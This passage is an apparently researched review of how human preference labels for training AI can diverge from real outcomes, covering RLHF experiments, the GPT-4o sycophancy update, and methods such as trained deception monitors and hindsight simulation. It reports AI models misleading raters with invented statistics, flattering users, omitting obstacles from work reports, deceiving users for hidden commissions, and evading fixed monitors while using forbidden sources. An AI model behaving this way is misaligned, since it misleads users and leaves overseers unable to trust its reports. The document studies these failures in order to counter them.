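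Wang and colleagues found a cruder mismatch in 2,504 of the 77,012 original Skywork pairs. Their pipeline had cut off the text before the end of the prompt, so the reward model received the same input for both answers. These pairs do no harm, but the model learns nothing from them, because identical inputs always get the same score and the formula gives 50% whichever answer was labeled better.

### Is formatting part of quality?

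Debiasing assumes that the reward model should ignore the feature. But if raters choose a numbered recipe because it is easier to follow, a reward model that ignores lists misses a real preference.

The evidence supports this objection for some features. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that when people were shown nearly the same content with and without a list, they mostly chose the list. The refusal problem in *Patterning in Practice* is a similar case involving length. The longer answer was better because it did what the user asked, and a method that discouraged length also discouraged helpfulness.

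For other features the objection is weak. People did not share the reward models' preference for vagueness and jargon, and nobody benefits when an extra phrase raises the score of a false statement about quantum mechanics above that of a true one. Even for length, what people prefer depends on the setting. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 AI judges, including two reward models, against the choices of programmers. In coding conversations from Chatbot Arena, the judges favored longer explanations and the programmers favored shorter ones, although voters on that site generally prefer longer responses. The two reward models, both small, agreed with the programmers only 46% to 61% of the time across three kinds of coding task.

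The usual tests of debiasing can't show whether it also removes a preference for useful formatting. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model with two outputs, one for quality and one for format, which together had to fit the labels. A penalty kept the quality output from tracking the amount of bold text or lists. This lowered the win rate for bold text from 89% to about 54% with no loss of accuracy on RewardBench. But the researchers had first removed from RewardBench the pairs in which only one answer had the format, and a useful list could have made the difference in those pairs.

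Bharadwaj and colleagues want the reward model to favor a feature about as often as people do, which is a more sensible target than complete indifference. This works if people want lists for some questions and not for others, because the reward model then has to learn which questions call for a list. It works less well if people have the same slight preference for lists on every question, since a correct reward model would then score the list slightly higher every time and so favor it more often than people do.

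Zhang and colleagues add that a format can cause problems even if people do like it, because a policy can add bold text more easily than it can improve an answer. Raters who liked a few bold words in the answers they compared have not said they want bold text in every paragraph, and the reward model may have no labels that show how much is too much.

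## After training, do raters' approval and real outcomes come apart?

After training, raters may approve of a model's work more even though it is no better. Users are less likely to notice this than the overuse of bold text. Researchers have to measure approval and outcomes separately to detect it, and few studies have done both.

When raters' approval and real outcomes differ, there are three possible explanations. Suppose a rater in the photo example chooses the careless clean-up. The rater may not have seen the commands because the tool hid them. The rater may have seen them but not noticed that the model compared only file names. Or the rater could have understood the risk and still valued free disk space more than a few lost pictures. Showing the commands helps only in the first case. In the second, the rater needs more time or better tools. In the third, the rater has made no mistake,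 even if the developer was trying to measure something else.

### Judging a model before and after training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on human approval makes a model's mistakes harder to spot. They used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, the model answers a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens by picking one of two options and arguing for it. Three to five people, working without a time limit, had determined each correct answer. In the programming task, the model writes a Python program, which counts as correct only if it passes all the benchmark's tests, an average of 34 per problem.

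The researchers trained small language models with PPO, using two rewards for reading and one for programming. For reading, the task-specific reward came from a reward model trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the general reward came from one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. There were too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. This rule imitated raters in a pilot study, who had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own.

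This rule agreed with human verdicts (a correlation of 0.59) about as well as people agreed with each other (0.63). Human verdicts correlated less with actual correctness (0.49), which suggests that people made some of the same mistakes.

Thirty-five experienced readers and ten programming students then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. Each task had 250 questions. Readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the whole passage. Programmers had ten minutes and could run the code on their own tests. Correct verdicts earned more money than incorrect ones, for example $3 instead of $1.50 in the reading task.

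Training barely changed how often the outputs were correct, but it changed the verdicts considerably.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs that raters approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that raters accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

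The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in difficulty can't explain the increase. After training with the task-specific reward, raters were wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

The first two rows also show which mistakes increased. If accuracy stayed the same, the programming figures imply that raters accepted about 14 more wrong programs per 100 and treated correct ones almost as before. The figures for reading with the task-specific reward imply that, per 100 answers, raters accepted about 11 more wrong ones and rejected about five more correct ones. That training therefore made the arguments a worse guide to whether an answer was correct, mostly because raters accepted more wrong answers.

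The error rate rose for 71% of raters with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% in programming, so a few gullible raters can't explain the result. Reduced effort can't explain it either. Readers used their full three minutes in both cases, and programmers spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

The outputs suggest what went wrong. On a question about the effect of redirecting money toward open-access journals, the model defended the same wrong answer before and after training. It first relied on general remarks, but after training it invented economic statistics, and a rater wrote that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." The trained model's arguments were also more consistent, whereas the earlier model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending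 the other.

In programming, the trained model wrote more tangled code with fewer separate functions, so raters relied more on running tests. In one published pair, both programs were wrong. The program from before training passed 58% of the benchmark's tests, and its clear structure made the error easy for raters to find. The program from after training passed only 27% of the benchmark's tests but passed every test its rater wrote.

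Misjudgment is the best explanation for these errors. The raters had the passage or the program in front of them, and the payments make it unlikely that they cared about something other than correctness. But three minutes is enough to read only about a fifth of a 5,000-token passage, so raters didn't have time to use much of the information. Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time limit, so it is unclear how many errors more time would have prevented. The raters also judged outputs one at a time, and a direct comparison might have exposed some of the mistakes.

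### Training on correctness instead

To check whether the imperfect rewards were the cause, the researchers also trained models directly on correctness, rewarding them only for the right answer in the reading task and only for passing every test in programming. Raters judged these models' outputs on 160 of the questions.

These models became more accurate, while approval rose only slightly or fell. Raters' acceptance of wrong outputs increased much less than it had with the original rewards. In programming, raters also became more confident, and their confidence better matched whether the outputs were correct.

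The control supports the view that the original rewards taught the models to mislead, but the comparison is harder to interpret on the reading task. Rewarding only the choice of answer did not train the model to improve its argument. Its explanations were generally unconvincing, and raters often said they were unsure. A fairer control would reward both correct answers and clear arguments for them, then test whether raters accept the wrong answers that remain.

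### The missing passages

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) report serious problems in the experiment's code. During training on the reading task, the reward models received the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but never the passage. The policy received only the beginning of the passage, because the code cut the text to a few hundred tokens. GPT-4o, which they used to check the remaining text, classified it as insufficient to determine the answer in 86% to 88% of cases.

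A policy in that position can rarely find the right answer, and a reward model without the passage can't distinguish a real quotation from an invented one. So the easiest way to raise the score is to write a better-sounding argument. The critics also found that their own copies of the trained policy chose the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then repeated the training with the general reward, but gave the whole passage to both the policy and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

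Cutting the passages again while keeping the other two changes left accuracy not much better than chance. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the result did not meet the critics' definition of reward hacking. A policy could fall outside that definition and still become more persuasive without becoming more accurate. Ruling this out would require new human ratings, which Chandna and colleagues did not collect. No other team appears to have repeated the human part of the experiment.

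Wen's team replied that the missing information was part of the design, because people checking long texts in limited time also work with incomplete information. The critics answered that the paper never mentions this choice and presents its training as standard practice.

The critics are right about the broad claim. The reading results are weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF produces misleading models, because a developer training a model to answer questions about a document would normally let the model read it. The rerun suggests that this access gives the model a better way to earn reward than bluffing.

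These results are still useful evidence about a narrower case, in which the reward model can't check the facts. Arguments optimized to satisfy a reward model without access to the passage also convinced human raters, who had the whole passage and could have looked things up. This resembles the deceptive inflation that Lang and colleagues describe. It could also happen outside this experiment, because some reward models, such as GopherCite's, are designed to receive only part of the evidence.

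The criticism also applies to the programming result, but less strongly. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that raters found hard to read. The reward also came from two easy tests rather than a model trained on human labels. The result is good evidence that a policy rewarded for passing a shallow check can learn to pass similar checks by people, but it is weaker evidence about preference labels.

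### The GPT-4o update

One case involves real users of a commercial product but no controlled comparison. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

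OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including signals for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-up differs from a preference label because the user judges one answer without seeing an alternative. The company says the signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that user feedback can favor agreeable answers.

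OpenAI's update included changes to memory and fresher data as well as the feedback from the buttons. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but the company's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

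Harmless changes can add up, as in this invented example. Suppose a balanced reply scores 2 on the primary signal and 1 on user feedback, while a flattering reply scores 1 and 3. Each reply's total is a weighted average of its two scores.

| Weight on primary signal | Weight on user feedback | Balanced reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 70% | 30% | 1.7 | 1.6 |
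| 60% | 40% | 1.6 | 1.8 |

Changing the weights from 90/10 to 70/30 leaves the balanced reply ahead, so testing that change alone would reveal no problem. A second, smaller change then puts the flattering reply ahead.

The checks before release failed partly because they relied on similar evidence. OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices in side-by-side comparisons and amount of use. These users seemed to like it. If training has pushed a model toward answers that people approve of in the moment, asking more people for the same kind of approval will tend to suggest that the training worked. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the company released it because of the positive results from users, and later described that decision as "the wrong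 call".

In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. But user feedback was also among the signals that alerted OpenAI to the problem within two days of the full release.

This is a company's account of its own mistake, with no figures and no published comparison of the model with and without the new signal. It supports the claim that user feedback contributed, but doesn't show how much.

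The account fits best with users valuing something other than what the developer wanted. They could read the whole reply, and many apparently enjoyed agreement, while OpenAI's written guidelines for its models discourage sycophancy. But some users may have lacked information about the consequences. A person who is angry with a colleague might welcome encouragement to send a furious email and regret it the next day, or might never regret it. OpenAI published no measurements of what happened to users afterwards, so we can't tell from this case whether users lacked information or valued something different.

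### Good intentions, measured weeks later

A trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, measured what happened after people talked to a chatbot. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, recruited 2,302 people in the United Kingdom for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group talked about hobbies. Everyone rated the conversation straight away and said whether they intended to follow the chatbot's advice. About 95% returned two to three weeks later to report what they had done and how they felt.

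Of those who discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. People were about as willing to follow advice with serious consequences as advice with minor ones.

Following the advice had no detectable benefit for well-being. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem had slightly lower well-being than the hobby group, by 0.09 on a combined score (95% interval 0.03 to 0.15). At the follow-up, the groups did not detectably differ.

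The immediate ratings did predict behavior. People who said they intended to follow the advice were much more likely to do so. With intention accounted for, ratings of how concrete, safe or valuable the advice was did not detectably predict whether people followed it. In an exploratory analysis, people were also more likely to follow advice from conversations in which the chatbot flattered them more. This correlation may not mean that flattery led people to follow the advice, since a person's own manner can draw out flattery.

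Training an AI with a reward model based on people's intention to follow advice might therefore lead it to give advice that people act on, but the trial gives no reason to expect that advice to leave them better off than a chat about gardening would.

The control group also shows that a later measurement can mislead. In both groups, people who followed the advice had improved more by the follow-up than those who didn't, by 0.11 on the combined score among people with a personal problem and by 0.17 in the hobby group. In both groups, they also rated the advice about one point more helpful on a five-point scale. A developer with data only from people with a personal problem might conclude that the advice had worked, but people who are ready to make changes may both follow advice and feel better, whatever the advice is. A label based on how users feel weeks later would include this difference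 between people along with any effect of the answer.

The trial shows that a conversation can influence people without benefiting them, but it did not directly test preference labels. Participants didn't compare two answers, and nobody trained a model on their ratings. Participants also reported their own behavior, the researchers filtered out potentially harmful messages, and a single conversation may have been too short to change anyone's well-being.

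Part of the explanation is that nobody can know right after a conversation how the advice will turn out, and a fuller transcript would not have told the participants. Participants may also have cared about outcomes other than well-being. For example, someone who follows career advice to get a pay rise may be satisfied with the rise even if their score on a well-being questionnaire doesn't change. The trial didn't measure whether people achieved what they had asked for help with, so it can't separate these explanations.

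### Ratings that change with use

Opinions of a model can also change with repeated use. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) studied 992 people who discussed relationships with a language model on five consecutive days. The researchers randomly assigned them to a model that kept no information about them, one that received summaries of their earlier conversations, or one that received a summary of their survey answers. Changes in how competent, useful and close the model seemed depended more on repeated exposure than on this personal information.

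A person may therefore give a different label on the fifth day than in a first conversation. Neither label is necessarily better, since the user may have learned what the model is good at or may just have grown used to it. Both labels are users' opinions of the model, so the change doesn't show whether later opinions match outcomes more closely.

Akbulut and colleagues also describe earlier experiments in which sycophantic advice reduced people's intentions to act considerately in conflicts with others, and longer exposure affected their satisfaction with their social lives. If a chatbot persuades someone not to apologise to a friend, some of the harm falls on the friend, who never rates the answer. The user's rating might leave out that harm, and giving the user more information would not necessarily help, because the user may not give the friend's interests much weight.

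### Obstacles that the report leaves out

An agent's report can also differ from the work it did. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November 2026, the two new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than the earlier GPT-6 Astra. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this problem under the heading "Blocker Deception".

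In the photo task, the closing report might similarly omit that one subfolder failed to open. A rater who read only the report might prefer it to an honest report that the job was incomplete.

Like the false reports that Smyth and colleagues found, these omissions show that finished models' reports don't always match their work. OpenAI does not trace the omissions to rater labels, so the finding doesn't favor any of the three explanations. Human raters, or an automatic grader that checked only the final files, may have rewarded clean reports. The models could also have learned to leave out problems by imitating example reports that rarely mention them.

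Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced how often the models failed to report obstacles, so inability explains at most part of the problem.

A developer could test whether the labels cause these omissions by training two copies of the same model on comparisons of the same agent runs. Raters for one copy would see only the closing reports, while raters for the other would also see a list of the obstacles. If the first copy left out more obstacles on new tasks, the raters' missing information would be the cause. If both copies left them out equally often, the developer could ask raters who had seen the list why they preferred reports that omitted obstacles. Some might have overlooked the obstacles, and others might have noticed them and not minded.

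## Can labels be made to track outcomes better?

Developers can change what raters see, when raters judge, or how labels are interpreted during training. They can also replace the labels with a direct measure of the outcome. Which of these helps depends on whether the raters lacked information, misjudged what they saw, or wanted something different from the developer.

### Breaking answers into claims

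Raters skip more of an answer as it goes on, so making long answers easier to compare might produce better labels. In *DxHF*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested an interface that uses GPT-4 to break each answer into short claims. For example, it splits "has written and directed two short films" into one claim about writing and another about directing. Claims that seem less relevant to the question appear in paler text, and lines connect similar claims in the two answers. Raters can still read the original text.

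In the study, 160 people each judged five pairs of answers with this interface and five in plain text. Participants chose the correct answer 66.3% of the time with the interface and 61.6% without it. The gain rose to 6.4 points when the researchers left out people who had said they were completely certain. The interface added an average of 18 seconds per comparison.

However, the study counted as "correct" whichever answer was preferred in the dataset of Bai and colleagues, whose raters often favored answers with dead links. Anyone who used the claims to spot a mistake the original rater had missed would have been marked wrong. The study therefore shows that the interface made people agree more with earlier raters, but not that it made their choices more accurate. It also used only ten pairs and excluded questions that needed specialist knowledge, where help with checking could matter most.

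If the goal is agreement with earlier raters, the interface is good value. If each plain-text label has a 61.6% chance of matching the target and raters make mistakes independently, a majority of three labels would match 67% of the time, about as often as one label from the new interface. Collecting the two extra labels would take longer than the 18 seconds the interface adds to each comparison, since the study excluded people who spent less than ten seconds on a comparison. At the study's pay of £6 for half an hour, the interface would add about £600 to the cost of 10,000 comparisons.

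The interface could also mislead raters. One participant warned that people might study the claims without reading the text as a whole, and Shi and colleagues say the interface is poorly suited to judging tone, style or coherence. They also acknowledge that the language model behind the display could introduce its own bias. For example, if it gave a low relevance score to a claim about a drug dose, a dangerous error in that claim would appear in pale grey.

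The claims come only from the answer, so they don't cover what the answer leaves out. In the photo task, the interface could draw attention to the claim that the assistant deleted 212 duplicates, but not to the fact that the assistant compared only file names.

### Search results and AI critiques

Raters need other sources to find what an answer omits. Some tools, including the one Wang and colleagues used for HelpSteer3, let raters search the web. This avoids one weakness of WebGPT's references, which the model chose to support its own answer. But searching takes time, and raters can't use it to find out which commands an agent ran on someone's laptop.

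Another option is to have a second AI model point out flaws. Lang and Forré describe earlier research in which model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. They also ask why anyone should trust the critic. One proposed answer is a debate, in which two models argue before a human judge. In studies Lang and Forré cite, training the debaters to be more persuasive made judges better at identifying the truth.

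A critic is most useful when it can read the parts of the trajectory that the rater can't. Li and colleagues propose training such a critic alongside the agent, in what they call an evaluation-side partially observable game. The agent does the task and earns a reward for its visible results. A second model, the monitor, reads the full trajectory and either accuses the agent of deception or reports that it found none. A third model, the verifier, scores the monitor's statement:

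- 1 for a correct accusation
- 0 for correctly reporting no deception
- −1 for anything else, such as a false accusation or a missed deception

Training teaches the monitor to earn higher scores, while the verifier stays fixed. The agent loses reward when the verifier accepts an accusation:

agent's reward = reward for visible results − λ × verifier's score

Here λ sets the size of the penalty. The researchers treat negative scores as zero in this formula, so the agent gains nothing from the monitor's mistakes.

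In the earlier install example, when the rater thought an empty log had a 10% chance of meaning a hidden failure, hiding errors looked 0.25 points better on average than showing them. Half the installs fail, so a monitor that catches every hidden failure adds an average penalty of λ/2 for hiding errors. Showing errors is then better for the agent when λ is above 0.5.

Li and colleagues prove a general version for a perfect verifier. If some truly best policy involves no deception, and the penalty for deceiving always exceeds the resulting shift in evaluation error, then the agent will be honest whenever it and the monitor are both doing as well as they can. The penalty condition is stricter than necessary. In the install example, the evaluation error shifts by 2.25 points, so the theorem requires λ to be above 4.5.

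The guarantee can hold despite some verifier errors. A correct report of no deception should score 0, and a false accusation should score −1. If the verifier's average score for any statement is off by at most ε, the correct report averages at least −ε and the false accusation at most −1 + ε. The correct report therefore still scores higher on average as long as ε is below 0.5, but the penalty must also remain large enough to deter the agent.

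### How well the trained critic worked

The researchers tested the method on small language models in three settings. In a role-play, the agent had made a mistake or was pursuing a selfish goal, and a user asked about it. In a question-answering task, the agent could look up the correct answers in a forbidden source. In an online shop, it could use restricted tools that made buying easier. The agents had already learned to take these shortcuts through ordinary reinforcement learning. The table gives results for the largest agent, Qwen3-8B.

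| Training method | Deceptive replies in the role-play | Correct answers without the forbidden source | Successful purchases without restricted tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible results only | 30.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Fixed monitor, verdict only | 80.1% | 35.1% | 76.6% |
| Fixed monitor, written critique | 96.6% | 37.6% | 80.5% |
| Monitor trained with the agent | 7.2% | 47.4% | 85.9% |
| Smaller monitor trained with the agent | 5.6% | 47.8% | 85.2% |

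With a fixed monitor, the agents' deception often fell at first and then rose again, because training reinforced evasive replies that got past the monitor. In one role-play, an agent earning secret commissions on expensive brands said it recommended them for their higher quality. A monitor that keeps learning can adapt to such excuses. The smaller monitor did about as well as the larger one.

The honest agent received less approval in the role-play, where the reward model gave it an average score of 2.41, compared with 3.16 for the agent trained only on visible results. A developer choosing by this score alone would have picked the more deceptive agent.

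The experiments also show how critiques can mislead a judge, although the judge here was an AI model. In the full method, a simple program first checks that the evidence the monitor quotes appears in the record. The verifier then accepted 2% of invalid critiques and rejected 9% of valid ones. Without this check, the verifier accepted 51% of invalid critiques, and the agent used the forbidden source almost every time. A tool that shows critiques to human raters could run the same check with very little computation.

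These error rates don't establish that the theorem applies. Li and colleagues compare average errors with the limit of 0.5, but the theorem requires the verifier to stay within that limit for every possible statement. A verifier that consistently accepts one particular false accusation violates this condition, even if it judges every other statement correctly.

The researchers also planted the shortcuts themselves, so the record contained clear evidence of misconduct, and real deception may leave less. The method targets deception rather than poor work, so an agent that deletes photos by file name and openly says so could escape the penalty. The method also requires training a second model and running a third on every trajectory. It doesn't help with advice whose consequences come later, because the record ends before they happen.

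### Judging after a simulated outcome

When people rate advice immediately, they have to predict how it will turn out, and the advice itself can distort their prediction. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) address this by showing the rater a simulated outcome before asking for a label.

The researchers express this as a difference between two values:

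foresight value = Σ b(s | z) × U(s, z)

hindsight value = Σ w(s) × U(s, z)

Here s is a possible state of the world, such as one in which a television has 8K resolution, and z is the user's state of mind after the conversation. U(s, z) is the benefit the user can expect in s, given what they will choose to do. b(s | z) is the probability the user assigns to s, and w(s) is the probability a simulator assigns to it without access to the conversation.

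The conversation affects both values by influencing what the user buys, but it also affects the foresight value by influencing how good the purchase seems. A false claim about a television can therefore raise the foresight value without making the television any better.

The main experiment simulates a shop with three versions of a product. The chatbot knows each version's price and features, while the customer doesn't know the features and has one absolute requirement. After the conversation, the customer buys one version or nothing. The researchers measure the result as follows:

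- Buying nothing scores 0.
- Buying an item that doesn't meet the requirement scores −1.
- Buying an item that does meet it scores the lowest price of any suitable item divided by the price paid.

In one published example, a customer wanted the cheapest television with 8K resolution. Televisions A and C both had 8K, and cost $1,860 and $1,438. Television B cost $1,010, but its listing didn't specify the resolution. A chatbot trained on immediate feedback said that B had 8K, and the customer bought it. A chatbot trained with hindsight recommended C.

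Suppose a customer has both conversations and believes the false claim about B. B then seems to be the cheapest suitable television, with a score of 1, and C seems to score 1,010 / 1,438, or 0.70. If B doesn't have 8K, its actual score is −1 and C's is 1.

| | Score in the customer's view | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| Buy B after the false claim | 1 | −1 |
| Buy C after the honest answer | 0.70 | 1 |

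If the customer's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the false conversation wins 57% of immediate comparisons, but only 12% of those made after the customer learns that B doesn't have 8K and that C does.

### Does the simulator have to be accurate?

Liang and colleagues argue that hindsight simulation helps even with an inaccurate simulator, because the simulator's mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot says, so training doesn't reward the chatbot for distorting them. The television example supports this for random mistakes. If the simulator is wrong about each television 20% of the time, and the customer counts a simulated success as 1 and a failure as −1, the honest conversation wins 73% of comparisons, down from 88% with a perfect simulator. It stays ahead as long as the simulator is right more than half the time.

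Consistent mistakes are more dangerous than random ones. If the simulator always predicts that the cheapest television has every feature, the labels will favor chatbots that recommend it. Nothing the chatbot says can cause this mistake, but training can still teach the chatbot to exploit it. An inaccurate simulator therefore does little harm only if its errors don't regularly favor particular advice.

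The paper's theorem deals with a different problem, which is that a simulation has to stop at some point. If each later step counts γ times as much as the one before, stopping after N steps changes the difference in value between two policies by at most:

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward per step − lowest reward per step) / (1 − γ)

With γ at 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is 3.1 points after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. Advice with slow effects therefore needs a long simulation. The theorem doesn't cover mistakes made within the simulation.

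The researchers also tested a weaker simulator. They trained the chatbot Llama-2-7B with PPO, first using the much larger Llama-3.1-70B as the simulator and then using the chatbot's own underlying model. Both measures in the table range from −1 to 1.

| Training labels | Satisfaction rating | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, large simulator | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, small simulator | 0.49 | 0.12 |

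With immediate labels, satisfaction rose during training while utility fell, and most customers ended up with an unsuitable product. Both simulators prevented this, though a utility of 0.18 is only slightly better than never buying anything. The small simulator's good result supports the claim that an inaccurate simulator can still help in this shop. But Liang and colleagues don't report how often the small simulator was wrong, so the experiment doesn't show how inaccurate a simulator can be before it stops helping.

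Predicting whether a television has 8K resolution is also easier than predicting whether someone should change careers. The researchers accept that some situations are too complex for a simple simulation. They found the same pattern for restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses, but those tests also used lists of known features.

### Simulated judges and real customers

Llama-3.1-70B, rather than a person, supplied the training labels. It played the customer and chose between two conversations in each of 10,000 training comparisons. To check these choices, the researchers showed each of ten scenarios to 30 people. The model's choice matched the majority in all ten, which is encouraging, but that result is consistent with a true agreement rate as low as 74%. Matching a majority of 30 also doesn't show that the model reproduces the mistakes of an individual rater.

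The researchers then tested the finished chatbots on 200 people. Each person received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, then asked the chatbot about the products and decided whether to buy one. They rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Those who had bought a product then learned whether it met the requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product.

| | Trained on immediate labels | Trained on hindsight labels |
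|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot. This is the study's strongest evidence for hindsight, because the people were real and the outcomes came from the actual product information. However, the people were shopping for an assigned requirement and weren't spending their own money. The study also didn't test whether labels from people would train a chatbot as well as labels from the simulated customer did.

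Seeing how one choice turned out may not reveal that another was better. In another published example, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Dishwasher A had them for $950 and B for $770, but a chatbot trained with hindsight said only A had them. The customer bought A, which met the requirement but scored only 0.81. The simulated outcome covered only the purchase, so it didn't show that B was cheaper. Liang and colleagues suggest that this kind of feedback might still encourage a chatbot to conceal prices. They also tested a version that reveals everything about all the options, but real customers seldom learn that much.

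Simulating outcomes avoids the wait for real ones, which was two to three weeks in the British trial of personal advice. But generating the full set of labels took more than two days of computing, and the simulated judge needed four graphics processors.

### Asking about the long term

An easier option is to ask raters to think further ahead. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of ranking advice on self-discipline. They collected four replies to each of 50 posts from a Reddit forum: two popular comments from the forum, one reply from GPT-4o and one from GPT-5. People with experience of giving advice, such as teachers, fitness coaches and counselors, ranked the replies once for overall effectiveness and once for likely long-term benefit.

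Both AI models ranked above the forum's comments, and their lead grew when raters were asked about long-term benefit. In a second study, the researchers had a language model revise human and AI advice. The revised human comments ranked first for overall quality, but the revised GPT-4o replies ranked first for long-term benefit, so a developer who switched questions would have trained a model on different top-ranked advice.

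These rankings don't show which question produces better labels, because the raters never learned what happened to anyone who followed the advice. The long-term question still measures what Liang and colleagues call foresight value. Asking it may get raters to consider consequences they would otherwise ignore, but it doesn't correct a false belief. For example, a customer who wrongly thinks television B has 8K will also expect to be happy with it in a year.

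The question adds little time or cost, so it is worth asking when a rater knows enough to predict the consequences but might not think about them. An experienced coach, for example, may well recognise a routine that people abandon after a week. But if a rater is judging a claim about a product they have never seen, putting a later date in the question gives them no more information.

### Correcting for what raters believed

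Lang and Forré leave the display and the question alone and change how training interprets the label. Their belief model describes an output by its features, such as whether a program works and whether it has a security hole. The output's true value depends on the features it has, while the rater's judgment depends on the features the rater thinks it has:

true value = Σ actual strength of feature × value of feature

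rater's value = Σ believed strength of feature × value of feature

Suppose raters give a program 2 points for working and −5 for having a security hole. Program A works but has a hole that the rater misses, so the rater gives it 2 instead of −3. Standard training treats that score as a judgment of everything in the program, including the hole. If a working program without a hole also gets 2, a reward model can fit both scores by assigning security holes a value of 0.

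If the developer knows that the rater missed the hole, they can infer from A's score only that a working program is worth 2. They still don't know the value of a security hole, and the labels would even fit a reward model that treats holes as good. Suppose the rater notices a hole in program B, which also works, and values B at −3. Since a working program is worth 2, the hole must be worth −5. The developer can then correct A's score to −3, although the rater never noticed A's hole.

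This works only if raters notice each kind of problem at least some of the time. The developer also needs to know which features the raters care about, how strongly each output has them, and how strongly the raters believe it does. That is demanding, because a developer who can find the hole in program A already knows more about it than the rater did. From the labels, the developer learns only how much people mind such problems. The main theory also assumes that the developer knows the rater's value for each output as a number. Preference labels give only the differences between these values, so using them requires further assumptions.

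Lang and Forré show that the developer can use a larger set of features than the rater's if weighted sums of those features reproduce everything the rater cares about and believes, and if the labels still leave no ambiguity. They suggest using the internal activity of a capable AI model as this larger set. A second version of the model would imitate the rater's limited understanding. The developer would fit the reward to the second version's internal activity as it processes what raters saw, then apply that reward to the original model's internal activity as it processes the full trajectory.

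The paper suggests creating the second version by telling the model to think like a typical human evaluator, training it further, or using an earlier, less capable copy. It calls this the most speculative part of the proposal and includes no experiments. The instruction might change what the model writes without changing its internal activity in the same way.

If raters lack information but not skill, the proposal becomes simpler. The developer trains the reward model only on what the rater saw, then uses it to score full trajectories. In the install example, the reward model would never learn to reward the command that discards error messages, because its training data would contain only the logs. The method needs no extra time from raters, but nobody yet knows how well a reward model would score full trajectories without having been trained on any.

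### Replacing labels with automatic checks

For some tasks, a program can measure the outcome directly. In the photo task, it could compare the folder before and after the clean-up and check whether every deleted picture still has an identical copy. This would take seconds, catch all 22 lost pictures, and be much more reliable than asking a rater to predict the result from two closing messages.

A check can catch only the errors it covers. Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing two easy tests and got code that misled people, but when they required programs to pass every test, the models became more accurate. A proof can cover every possible input, but only for the property that someone wrote down. For example, if a sorting program is only required to return a list in order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass. The specification must also require the output to contain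 the same items as the input.

Checking the final result can also reward misconduct along the way. In a question-answering experiment, Li and colleagues trained three agents only on whether their answers were right, not on how they found them. After training, all three used the forbidden source at least 99.7% of the time. Qwen3-8B answered 33% of the questions correctly without that source before training and 0% after.

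In the simulated shop, the utility formula could have replaced the labels, because the researchers knew every product's features and every customer's requirement. But the formula counts only the requirement and the price. It also gives a zero both to a customer who sensibly leaves because the shop has nothing suitable and to one who leaves because the chatbot didn't mention a suitable product.

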